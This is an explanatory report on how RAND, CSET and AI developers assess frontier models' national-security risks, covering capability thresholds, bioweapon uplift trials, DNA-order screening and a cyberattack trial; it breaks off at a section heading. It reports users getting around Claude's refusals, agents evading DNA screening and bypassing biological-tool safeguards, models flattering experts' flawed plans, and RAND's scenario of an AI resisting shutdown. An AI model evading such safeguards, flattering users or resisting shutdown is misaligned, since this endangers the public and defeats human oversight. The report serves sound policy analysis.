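# National security implications of frontier AI models: the assessments of RAND, CSET and the developers

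## Who assesses the security risks of frontier AI, and how?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at a given time. At the end of 2026, examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These models write software, analyze long documents and operate other programs, and the same skills can serve an army, a spy agency or a criminal. The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon* that Google used the model to find a flaw in software used by hospitals around the world. An intruder with the same model could have looked for the same flaw to steal patients' records.

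Private companies build frontier AI models, so governments depend heavily on others to tell them what the models can do. The companies have published widely on this question, as have two US research organizations, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

### The organizations

RAND is a nonprofit, nonpartisan research organization that has advised the US military and government since the 1940s. Its researchers write reports and shorter "perspectives" and testify before Congress. Its Center on AI, Security, and Technology studies subjects such as AI-assisted biology, the protection of AI systems from theft and the computing power frontier models need. Donors fund much of the center's work. RAND also publishes work by outside scholars on the politics of advanced AI, such as *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025),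 by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

CSET dates from 2019, and its executive director, Helen Toner, describes it in her *Letter from the Director* as Washington's first think tank devoted entirely to security and emerging technology. It hires people who can read foreign languages and handle large data sets, and their skills shape its research. For example, CSET researchers went through thousands of procurement documents to see which AI goods and services the Chinese military was trying to buy and from whom. Its readers are mainly policymakers, and when the White House science office asked for advice on a national AI plan, CSET sent recommendations.

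OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT. It sells subscriptions to individuals, businesses and universities, and charges software developers by the amount of text a model reads and writes. Its main safety document is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company also writes policy papers for governments. One of them, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, proposes that governments require developers, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control.

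Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its safety rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the policy, it publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and blacklisted it from military contracts, according to The Indian Express.

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, sets out its safety rules in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and reports test results for particular models in documents such as the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Meta and xAI also build frontier models. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, counted twelve developers with published safety policies like Google's.

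### Some terms

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. OpenAI gives a routine example for a recent model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in which the model reads incoming invoices and enters the details into accounting software.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training that make up the model. Someone who steals them can run the model on other machines indefinitely and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse, whereas someone who steals a customer's password can use the model only until the company notices.

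Uplift means how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with other available tools. If two groups of students plan the same laboratory procedure, one with a search engine and the other with a search engine and a model, the uplift is the difference between their results. The measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. Google uses a baseline without any generative AI, while Anthropic suggests, for one of its thresholds, a world that has only the best models of 2023. An analyst who compared the same model with whatever is free online today would find less uplift.

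Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. An example would be a single system that could do the jobs of a good software engineer and a good tax lawyer, and then retrain itself as an intelligence analyst. Authors disagree about what qualifies as AGI, and this explains some of their other disagreements.

### RAND's five hard problems

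In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on what AGI would mean for national security. Mitre, a RAND vice president, had earlier directed work on the Pentagon's 2018 defense strategy, and Predd is an engineer. They argued that AGI is plausible and that its consequences would be large enough for the government to start planning, but they did not forecast when or whether it would arrive.

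Mitre took the argument to a Senate subcommittee the following month. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers on demand, each as good as the top 1 percent of the profession. States normally take years to recruit and train hackers, which gives their opponents time to plan, but a million arriving at once would not. Mitre thought this could badly disrupt the offense-defense balance in cyberspace, meaning how easy technology makes attacking relative to defending.

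OpenAI has since made a smaller version of this announcement. In August 2026 it said that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and it paused some of its own work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Mitre's testimony sorts the dangers into five problems:

- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give its owner a decisive weapon. Mitre's example is a system so good at breaking through an enemy's cyberdefenses that one strike would leave the enemy unable to hit back in kind. No such tool existed when Mitre spoke to a defense audience in June 2025, according to SMA's summary of that talk (2025).
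- **Systemic shifts.** Power might move between countries without any single weapon being responsible. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. AGI could change whether forces can hide from sensors, for instance, or whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of cheap ones.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** A model might act as a "malicious mentor", explaining step by step how to make a dangerous weapon. Mitre grants that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is a long way from building one, but expects agents to take over some of the practical work.
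- **Artificial entities.** An AGI might act on its own in the world, against the intentions of the people who made it. In the extreme case it would resist being switched off.
- **Instability.** The race to build AGI might itself start a conflict. Here beliefs count as much as machines, because a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive lead may still decide to strike first.

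In an interview published by RAND, Mitre argues that the five problems can't be handled one at a time, because a policy that addresses one can worsen another. A crash program to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, makes sense to someone whose main worry is that another country will get there first, but it might also spur China to race, which would increase instability. Others want a moratorium until developers can show that they control their systems. That would address the risk of an AI system escaping human control, but it may hand the lead to China or another country, which could then turn the technology into a weapon. Mitre therefore advises against a strategy that "over-optimizes" for any one of the five problems.

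In the spoken version of the testimony, Mitre makes three modest suggestions for the government. Officials should keep track of what the models can do, because the government is not developing them. The armed services should experiment with the models on suitable networks and let operators try them. The government should also have plans ready for a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead.

Mitre and Predd reason from military history and from what AGI would by definition be able to do, not from tests of AI models. The testimony gives no probability for any of the five problems. Mitre suggested that the senators use the list to judge the next defense strategy, which is probably the right way to use it.

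### The developers' thresholds

All three companies start with the model itself and follow the same basic procedure. They name a danger, test the model for it, and apply stronger safeguards once the model meets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will apply them.

Google identifies dangers by working out the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the threshold as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. OpenAI selects only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

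Google assesses new frontier models before their first external release. Its testers give each model extra tools and computing time, because an attacker would do the same and testing without them would understate the model's abilities. They also set an alert level below the actual threshold, so that they are warned before a model reaches it. These assessments still involve a good deal of judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

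The safeguards consist of security measures, which protect the model's weights from theft, and deployment measures, which limit what users can get out of the model. For deployment, developers train the model to refuse some requests, monitor accounts and verify certain users' identities. Google staff then estimate the remaining risk. For a model at a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before release.

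OpenAI's Astra reached the top of such a scale. OpenAI has two levels for each danger, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human involvement, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's rules then require safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, and the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI stopped one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and described the stronger safeguards for its release.

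By late October a second model, Terra, which is used to enter invoices, had met OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI offered it to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and to developers at $1 per million input tokens (chunks of text), according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). A model that meets the threshold can still be sold once OpenAI judges that it has met the conditions this places on release.

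The three policies differ in what they cover. For OpenAI, the table uses the April 2025 version of its framework. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but Help Net Security was still describing the April 2025 version two months later.

| Danger | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | Yes | Yes, along with nuclear and radiological weapons |
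| Cyberattack | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in April 2025 | Yes, marked "exploratory" |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Two thresholds |
| AI that undermines human control | Yes | Under study, no threshold | A lower "tracked" level |
| Use by a government's own armed forces | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Anthropic's definitions are the most specific about who the model might help. Its threshold for known weapons concerns help to someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded team that could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to make something with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic's column has no cyber threshold, which looks odd next to the other two columns. Anthropic describes the policy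 as only one part of its approach to safety, and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on social effects.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed manipulation from the dangers its safety framework tracks in 2025, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

Google and Anthropic both borrow RAND's scale of security levels for protecting model weights. For a model that gives serious help with cyberattacks, Google recommends a level designed with insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers in mind. It acknowledges that such a model might interest well-resourced states, but argues that automated defenses could reduce the effect of a theft and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. Google keeps its highest recommendation for a model that could fully automate the work of its own AI researchers. A defense ministry might well rank these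 two capabilities differently.

All three companies' policies also take account of what rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the second list alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. It does promise to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. Google may count a release as adding little risk if equally capable models with weaker safeguards are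 already public. Each position is defensible on its own, but together they make the protection a threshold provides depend partly on the least careful company at the frontier.

The last row of the table matters most for national security. Google defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", which excludes an army that buys a model and keeps to its contract. Anthropic comes closest to covering the subject. It has a threshold for AI that could automate research in fields where fast progress might upset the global balance of power, including weapons development, but it currently tests only for the automation of AI research.

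### CSET's test of likelihood

CSET has no single doctrine on frontier AI, but one of its publications, *The PPOu Framework*, offers a method for sorting claims about misuse. Josh Goldstein of CSET and Girish Sastry of OpenAI write that they developed it because it was often unclear whether people were over- or underestimating the dangers. The framework deals only with how likely a harm is, although risk usually also depends on how severe the harm would be.

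CSET describes three stages of evidence about whether people will use a given AI system for a given harmful purpose. Plausibility is whether the system can serve that purpose at all. Performance is how well it does so. Observed use is whether anyone is using it that way in the real world.

Fake local news written for a foreign influence campaign illustrates the difference between plausibility, performance and observed use. A researcher who gets one passable article out of a chatbot has shown plausibility, and alarming headlines are often based on nothing more. To show performance, the researcher would have to compare the chatbot's articles with those of paid human writers, on how many readers they persuade and what they cost. Establishing observed use takes a different sort of investigator, who traces real campaigns back to the tools behind them. The people involved and their motives become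 fully visible only at this last stage, since a propagandist with an excellent tool available may stick with an older one out of habit or because it is cheaper.

The stages help place the other two approaches. Mitre's wonder weapon had reached the plausibility stage at most in 2025, since nobody had one to test. The developers' thresholds are mostly about performance. Google goes a little further, because its estimate of remaining risk can account for how often people have tried to misuse such models.

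### What each approach misses

Two of RAND's five problems, systemic shifts and instability, have almost no counterpart in the companies' policies. It is hard to see how they could, because no test of a single model will reveal that two governments have begun to fear each other more. Mitre and Predd can identify such problems because they start from states and their rivalries. Their list gives officials problems to worry about, but not the test results that would show one had arrived. It also ties all five problems to AGI, although a model may become dangerous in one field, such as hacking, well before anybody agrees that it is general.

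Crossing a threshold does trigger duties, but the company that wants to sell the model also decides whether the model has crossed one. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes Google for this, citing its reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability. Thresholds also direct attention toward outsiders who misuse or steal a model and away from governments that buy one.

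CSET's stages are a good defense against hype, and for common harms such as fraud or propaganda, evidence of observed use will usually settle disputes eventually. The stages work less well for the rarest and worst cases, such as biological weapons, because a government that waited for evidence of observed use would not act until after an attack.

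## Can frontier models help people make weapons of mass destruction?

RAND, CSET and the developers write far more about biological weapons than about chemical or nuclear ones. A contagious disease keeps spreading after the attack, and biological weapons require no equivalent of enriched uranium, which is so hard to get that guarding it stops nearly everyone from building a nuclear weapon.

Broadly, a biological attack has six steps. The attacker must form the intent, plan what to use and how, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent in a laboratory, turn it into something that can do harm on a large scale (weaponization), and release it where it will reach people. Failure at any step stops the attack, so a model that is excellent at planning may make no difference to someone who can't do the laboratory work.

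The parties disagree about which of these steps holds people back now, and therefore about what a model would change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that many people have the intent and lack only the ability, which models could supply. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at CSET, doubts that anybody knows whether knowledge is the real barrier. Steph Guerra, who heads RAND's work on AI and biology, said in a RAND podcast (2026) that AI could lower technical, operational and motivational barriers, help an attacker get around the controls on materials, and help design agents that do not exist in nature. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint body, expects AI agents to lower the barriers to entry for nonexperts and increase the maximum harm experts could cause.

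### Tests on paper

In January 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND published an early test of the planning step. Thirty-six people, from novices to experts, drew up plans for a large biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with the internet and one of two models. The plans made with a model were not significantly better, though one model seemed to help slightly and the other to hurt slightly. The models were from 2023 and often refused to answer, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

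Later tests covered laboratory work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic risks, wrote the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether models can say what an experienced virologist would do when an experiment goes wrong. Three dozen leading experts took portions of it and averaged 22 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while recent models on their own scored between 55 and 61 percent, about as well as teams of top virologists. Novices who could consult a model scored 28 percent, which is better than the experts but well below the models' own scores. This suggests that inexperienced users miss a good deal of the information a model can provide.

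AI agents can also do some of the computer work in biology. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks: programming a laboratory robot, designing pieces of DNA that fit together, and getting DNA orders past suppliers' safety checks. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, by RAND's Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks in older written tests no longer give evaluators useful information, though models have recently improved most on the hard tasks that are supposed to matter for real-world risk.

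### The dispute over tacit knowledge

For years the standard reassurance was that making weapons of mass destruction requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and find difficult to write down. On this view, a novice will ruin the experiment even with a perfect procedure from a model.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published with RAND, the scientists Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that people can put into words much of the supposedly tacit knowledge involved in making weapons. They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models can already guide a motivated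 user toward a biological weapon.

This is good evidence of what the models could say but weaker evidence of what a novice could do with the answers, because Brent and McKelvey judged them and no novice tried to follow them. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

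Both sides may be using "tacit knowledge" to cover several different skills. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) rank laboratory skills from easy to hard. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that this kind of expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse do not need it. The disagreement then comes down to which skills a given weapon requires, which is hard to discuss in public.

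### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet only. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

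Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent).

A headline could fairly read "AI gives novices no help", but nine successes in all are very few to go on. Newcombe's method, a standard way of comparing two small proportions, shows how few. It starts with a 95 percent interval for each group alone, which is 2.0 to 12.6 percent for the people with models and 2.8 to 14.5 percent for those without. It then combines the distances from each observed rate to the ends of its interval:

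- Upper limit: −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) ≈ +7 points
- Lower limit: −1.4 − √(3.2² + 7.9²) ≈ −10 points

The models might therefore have cut success to almost nothing or raised it by about 7 points. An increase of that size would take the internet group's 6.6 percent to roughly 13.5 percent, so the trial cannot rule out that models double a novice's chance of finishing. Hong and colleagues' interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the increase could be slightly more than a doubling. They also calculated that a trial like theirs would have only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

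Before the results came in, biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. The trial rules out a gain of 15 points, which is well outside the interval, but not a ratio of 2.25, which is inside it. The ratio is probably the better guide for a government, because if the same number of people try, doubling even a small chance of success doubles the number who succeed.

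The results differ slightly when partial progress is counted. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of finishing all three core tasks is the product of three probabilities, so one or two lucky people can change the main result. The single tasks have enough successes to compare.

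### Why the models did not help more

On the tacit-knowledge view, the participants failed because they lacked hands-on practice, and some of the trial's evidence fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube, where a beginner can watch someone perform a procedure, as their most helpful resource. People who used the models heavily did no better with the cells than people who barely used the models.

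Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any work by hand. Only 29 people began the laboratory work with a workable approach, and 12 of them (41 percent) finished the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, which made the laboratory work seem to be the obstacle, but many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

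The 41 percent is an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. The finding is still important for policy, because developers are already fixing bad advice for commercial reasons, while untrained people will be as clumsy next year as they were in 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that caused participants to fail.

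Trial results are published more slowly than new models are released. Four new frontier models with better biology skills appeared in the six months Active Site took to publish, according to the Hindustan Times, and the group planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026). That is a modest sum for a frontier developer, so time is probably scarcer than money.

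### Later tests, and some real attempts

The developers' own results since then are mixed. Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped PhD-level experts work much faster and write better plans for complex virology than they could with the internet alone, the Hindustan Times reports. But every plan still contained an error that would have made it fail. When an expert proposed something unworkable, the model often encouraged the idea and elaborated on it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programs, says the people who most need a model's help are the least able to notice when it is wrong.

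In November 2026 the developer Reflection published a trial of its Beam model in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a single dangerous virus on paper, without entering a laboratory, with help from either Beam or an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model gives a novice material uplift. It also concedes that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, which is a good reason to doubt such a firm conclusion.

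There is also now some evidence of what CSET calls observed use, and it mostly involves researchers rather than novices. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays The Guardian. Some users got around the restrictions after Claude blocked their requests. In one case the researchers wanted to plan experiments on a dangerous strain of bird flu. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the requests alone do not prove bad intent. Some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories, according to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's reporting.

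Filippa Lentzos of King's College London regards experts' use of AI as the more immediate danger, because it amplifies expertise that already exists. The same account describes only one suspected plot by amateurs. Police in India investigated a doctor and others who had used chatbots to read up on ricin, a poison, and who apparently meant to make it with kitchen utensils. It is unclear whether the chatbots helped.

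The best trial studied novices, but the reported attempts came mostly from trained people. Joe Torres, a senior author on the Active Site study, says the field still lacks good data on whether AI helps experienced biologists more or people who are good at using AI. Until somebody runs a laboratory trial with experts, the case for worrying about them rests on planning exercises and a handful of incidents.

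### "We cannot rule it out"

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all raised their safeguards in 2025 without waiting for such trials. None had shown that its models could help a beginner make a biological weapon, but each could no longer rule this out. Anthropic moved its strongest models to AI Safety Level 3, a name borrowed from the safety levels of biology laboratories, and said its aim was "not alarmism". By December 2025 OpenAI was describing GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. In August 2026 Anthropic still withheld protein design and other research biology skills from general users of its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

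The Active Site trial is consistent with this position, since a possible doubling is the sort of effect the companies said they could not rule out. But "cannot rule out" is a very easy standard for a danger to meet. A trial of 153 people can never rule out all uplift, so a company that waited for complete reassurance would never get it. The standard is reasonable for deciding on precautions with few drawbacks, but it is little help in judging how likely an attack is.

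In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that people who want to kill on a huge scale have so far rarely had the ability to do it. He reasons that somebody who can rent a powerful model no longer needs years of training. He fears that there are many such malicious but otherwise average people, and that one of them will eventually act. He adds that models may also let experts do more damage than before.

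Batalis points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. She told Transformer that people who have the skills do not necessarily want to use them. There have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, she says, which is too few to show whether lack of knowledge or something else has held people back. By contrast, researchers can study a huge number of successful and failed hacks.

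Her argument is strong against the idea that every trained biologist is a threat, but weaker against Amodei, who worries about people who would never have done a doctorate. A count of the people who want to cause a pandemic and lack only the knowledge would settle the question, but no one has that count. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently think that laboratory skill is one obstacle among several. The uplift in the Active Site result is well short of fivefold.

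Batalis also thinks the argument about AI draws attention away from plainer weaknesses in biosecurity. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) points out that pathogens already cause widespread harm without AI, and calls for measures that work whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. CSET found one gap in US oversight, which applies mainly to federally funded research, so the government sees much less of what privately funded laboratories do.

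### RAND's nine layers

Guerra and her coauthors at RAND (August 2026) proposed nine measures against the worst AI-enabled attacks, those at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. They would put several obstacles in an attacker's way, on the assumption that each will sometimes fail, and they match the measures to the attacker. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, but a state program can get both, so the defender has to make an attack costlier or the attacker more likely to be caught.

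| Measures | What they do | Whom they mainly stop |
|---|---|---|
| Three limits on dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open-weight models and managed access to sensitive systems | Disrupt | Individuals with few resources or little expertise |
| Wider screening of products and customers for the ingredients of biological weapons | Disrupt | The same individuals, at the point of purchase |
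| Two kinds of detection: real-time monitoring of how people use models, and shared warnings among companies, agencies and governments | Detect | Determined attackers who have found a way past the barriers |
| Early warning of outbreaks, attribution of attacks, and rapid response | Deter | Well-funded groups and states |

The least familiar idea here is that outbreak response can deter attacks, because an attack that doctors will spot and contain quickly is hardly worth the trouble and risk. This should work on a government that wants something from the attack, but less well on a group that does not care about being caught.

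Guerra says that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, so governments should start on the nine measures now, because some will take years to build. Limits on biological data could slow ordinary medical research, so Guerra suggests tiers of access that would still let legitimate scientists use the riskiest data sets. Several of the measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Limits on software may also fail because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, an AI agent may ignore, bypass or disable a safeguard built into a biological tool.

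### Screening DNA orders

Nearly everyone supports one of these layers, the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA online, and a supplier can check whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer is genuine. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Many large suppliers have screened voluntarily for years, but Batalis observed early in 2026 that no US law required it, so a bad actor might not need to evade screening at all.

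In June 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The other signatories, listed in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), include heads of DNA companies and Sayash Kapoor, a prominent skeptic of claims about AI. The signatories call the evidence on present AI risk "genuinely mixed" and say that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, which explains much of the agreement. Amodei can support screening because models are improving, and Batalis can support it because the gap predates the models. RAND includes screening among the nine layers. Screening also works the same way whichever model the attacker used, including an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards.

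Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids that screen have their own reason to want a law requiring screening, because they compete with suppliers that avoid the expense. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) adds that foreign suppliers may adopt US rules even without a treaty, to keep selling to American customers.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must then buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which have to verify their customers, report flagged orders and use screening software that a federal standards agency has checked. The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. Severance and Jordan explain in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about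 everyone else?* that the policy applies only to those who take federal money. A supplier that serves only private customers does not have to change its practices unless Congress passes one of two pending bills.

Screening has technical limits as well. Working only on computers, a Microsoft team designed 76,000 altered sequences for dangerous pathogens to show that such changes could get past suppliers' checks. Improved software now catches some altered sequences. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no model could reliably design DNA that both worked and escaped screening, which is mildly encouraging. However, agents in the ABC-Bench tests beat human experts at evading screening, so suppliers will have to keep updating their software.

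### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, which limits the damage that one attacker can do. In the best-known case, the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. The cult had managed the chemistry but botched the release, which could otherwise have killed hundreds or even thousands, according to Transformer. Most evaluations test whether a model can help someone make a chemical agent. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well, although AI agents already handle logistics competently. His point also applies to biological weapons and is a fair criticism of nearly all the trials described above.

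The obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is still getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which no model can supply. This is probably why nuclear weapons get so much less space in these assessments. Developers still struggle to assess the nuclear risk, because governments classify the knowledge needed to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. Anthropic therefore had specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, probe Claude for risky knowledge. In August 2025 the company announced a classifier, developed with the agency, that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from ordinary ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic put its accuracy at 96 percent in preliminary tests. Biology has no single comparable agency, and much of the relevant knowledge is already in published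 journals.

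## How much hacking skill do frontier models give an attacker?

Nearly all the work of hacking happens on computers, where an AI agent can do it directly. Hacking also requires no laboratory or controlled materials, so knowing how to attack gets an attacker much further than it does in biology.

### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose a gang wants a hospital's patient records. It first finds out which computers and programs the hospital uses. It then looks for a way in, which might be a stolen password or a vulnerability, a software flaw that an outsider can abuse. A program that uses a vulnerability is called an exploit. The first computer the gang enters rarely holds the records, so the gang collects more passwords and moves from machine to machine until it controls one with access to the database. It then copies the records, or locks them and demands a ransom. The gang has to stay hidden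 throughout, because a security team that notices it can stop it at any stage.

Most tests of hacking skill cover only part of what a real attack requires. In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the organizer prepares a computer with a deliberate weakness and hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind it. Anyone who submits the flag has solved the challenge, so scoring is simple, and evaluators can give people and models the same task. But the player knows that a weakness exists, usually needs only one or two skills, and is not penalized for setting off alarms.

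SC Media reports that researchers asked an AI agent and a human analyst to find out how an intruder might have entered a real cloud system. The agent found nothing after an hour and about 500 actions, while the analyst gained full access in about five minutes.

A test on a cyber range comes closer to a real attack. The range is a simulated network of many machines, and the attacker must link dozens of steps to take it over. But most ranges have nobody defending them.

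### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, commissioned RAND to measure how much the models help people who are not expert hackers carry out cyberattacks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe a randomized trial with 157 participants in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half the participants could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had no AI. Everyone attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up an attack.

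In general, the models made no statistically significant difference to how many people finished a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background.

A trial of this size cannot measure an 18-point gap precisely. If half the participants were novices, with 39 in each group, and about half of them finished, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be 1.96 × √(0.25/39 + 0.25/39) ≈ 0.22, or 22 points either way. The true effect could then be anywhere from about −4 to 40 points.

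Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave beginners enough basic skill, and perhaps enough confidence, to keep going, but did not help equally with every later task. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences were not significant either.

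The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40 percent of that group needed three or more follow-ups. In the Active Site biology trial, by contrast, the safety filters were off. RAND's result is therefore closer to what an ordinary customer could have got from the models in 2025 than to what the models could do without safeguards.

### The same challenges, with agents

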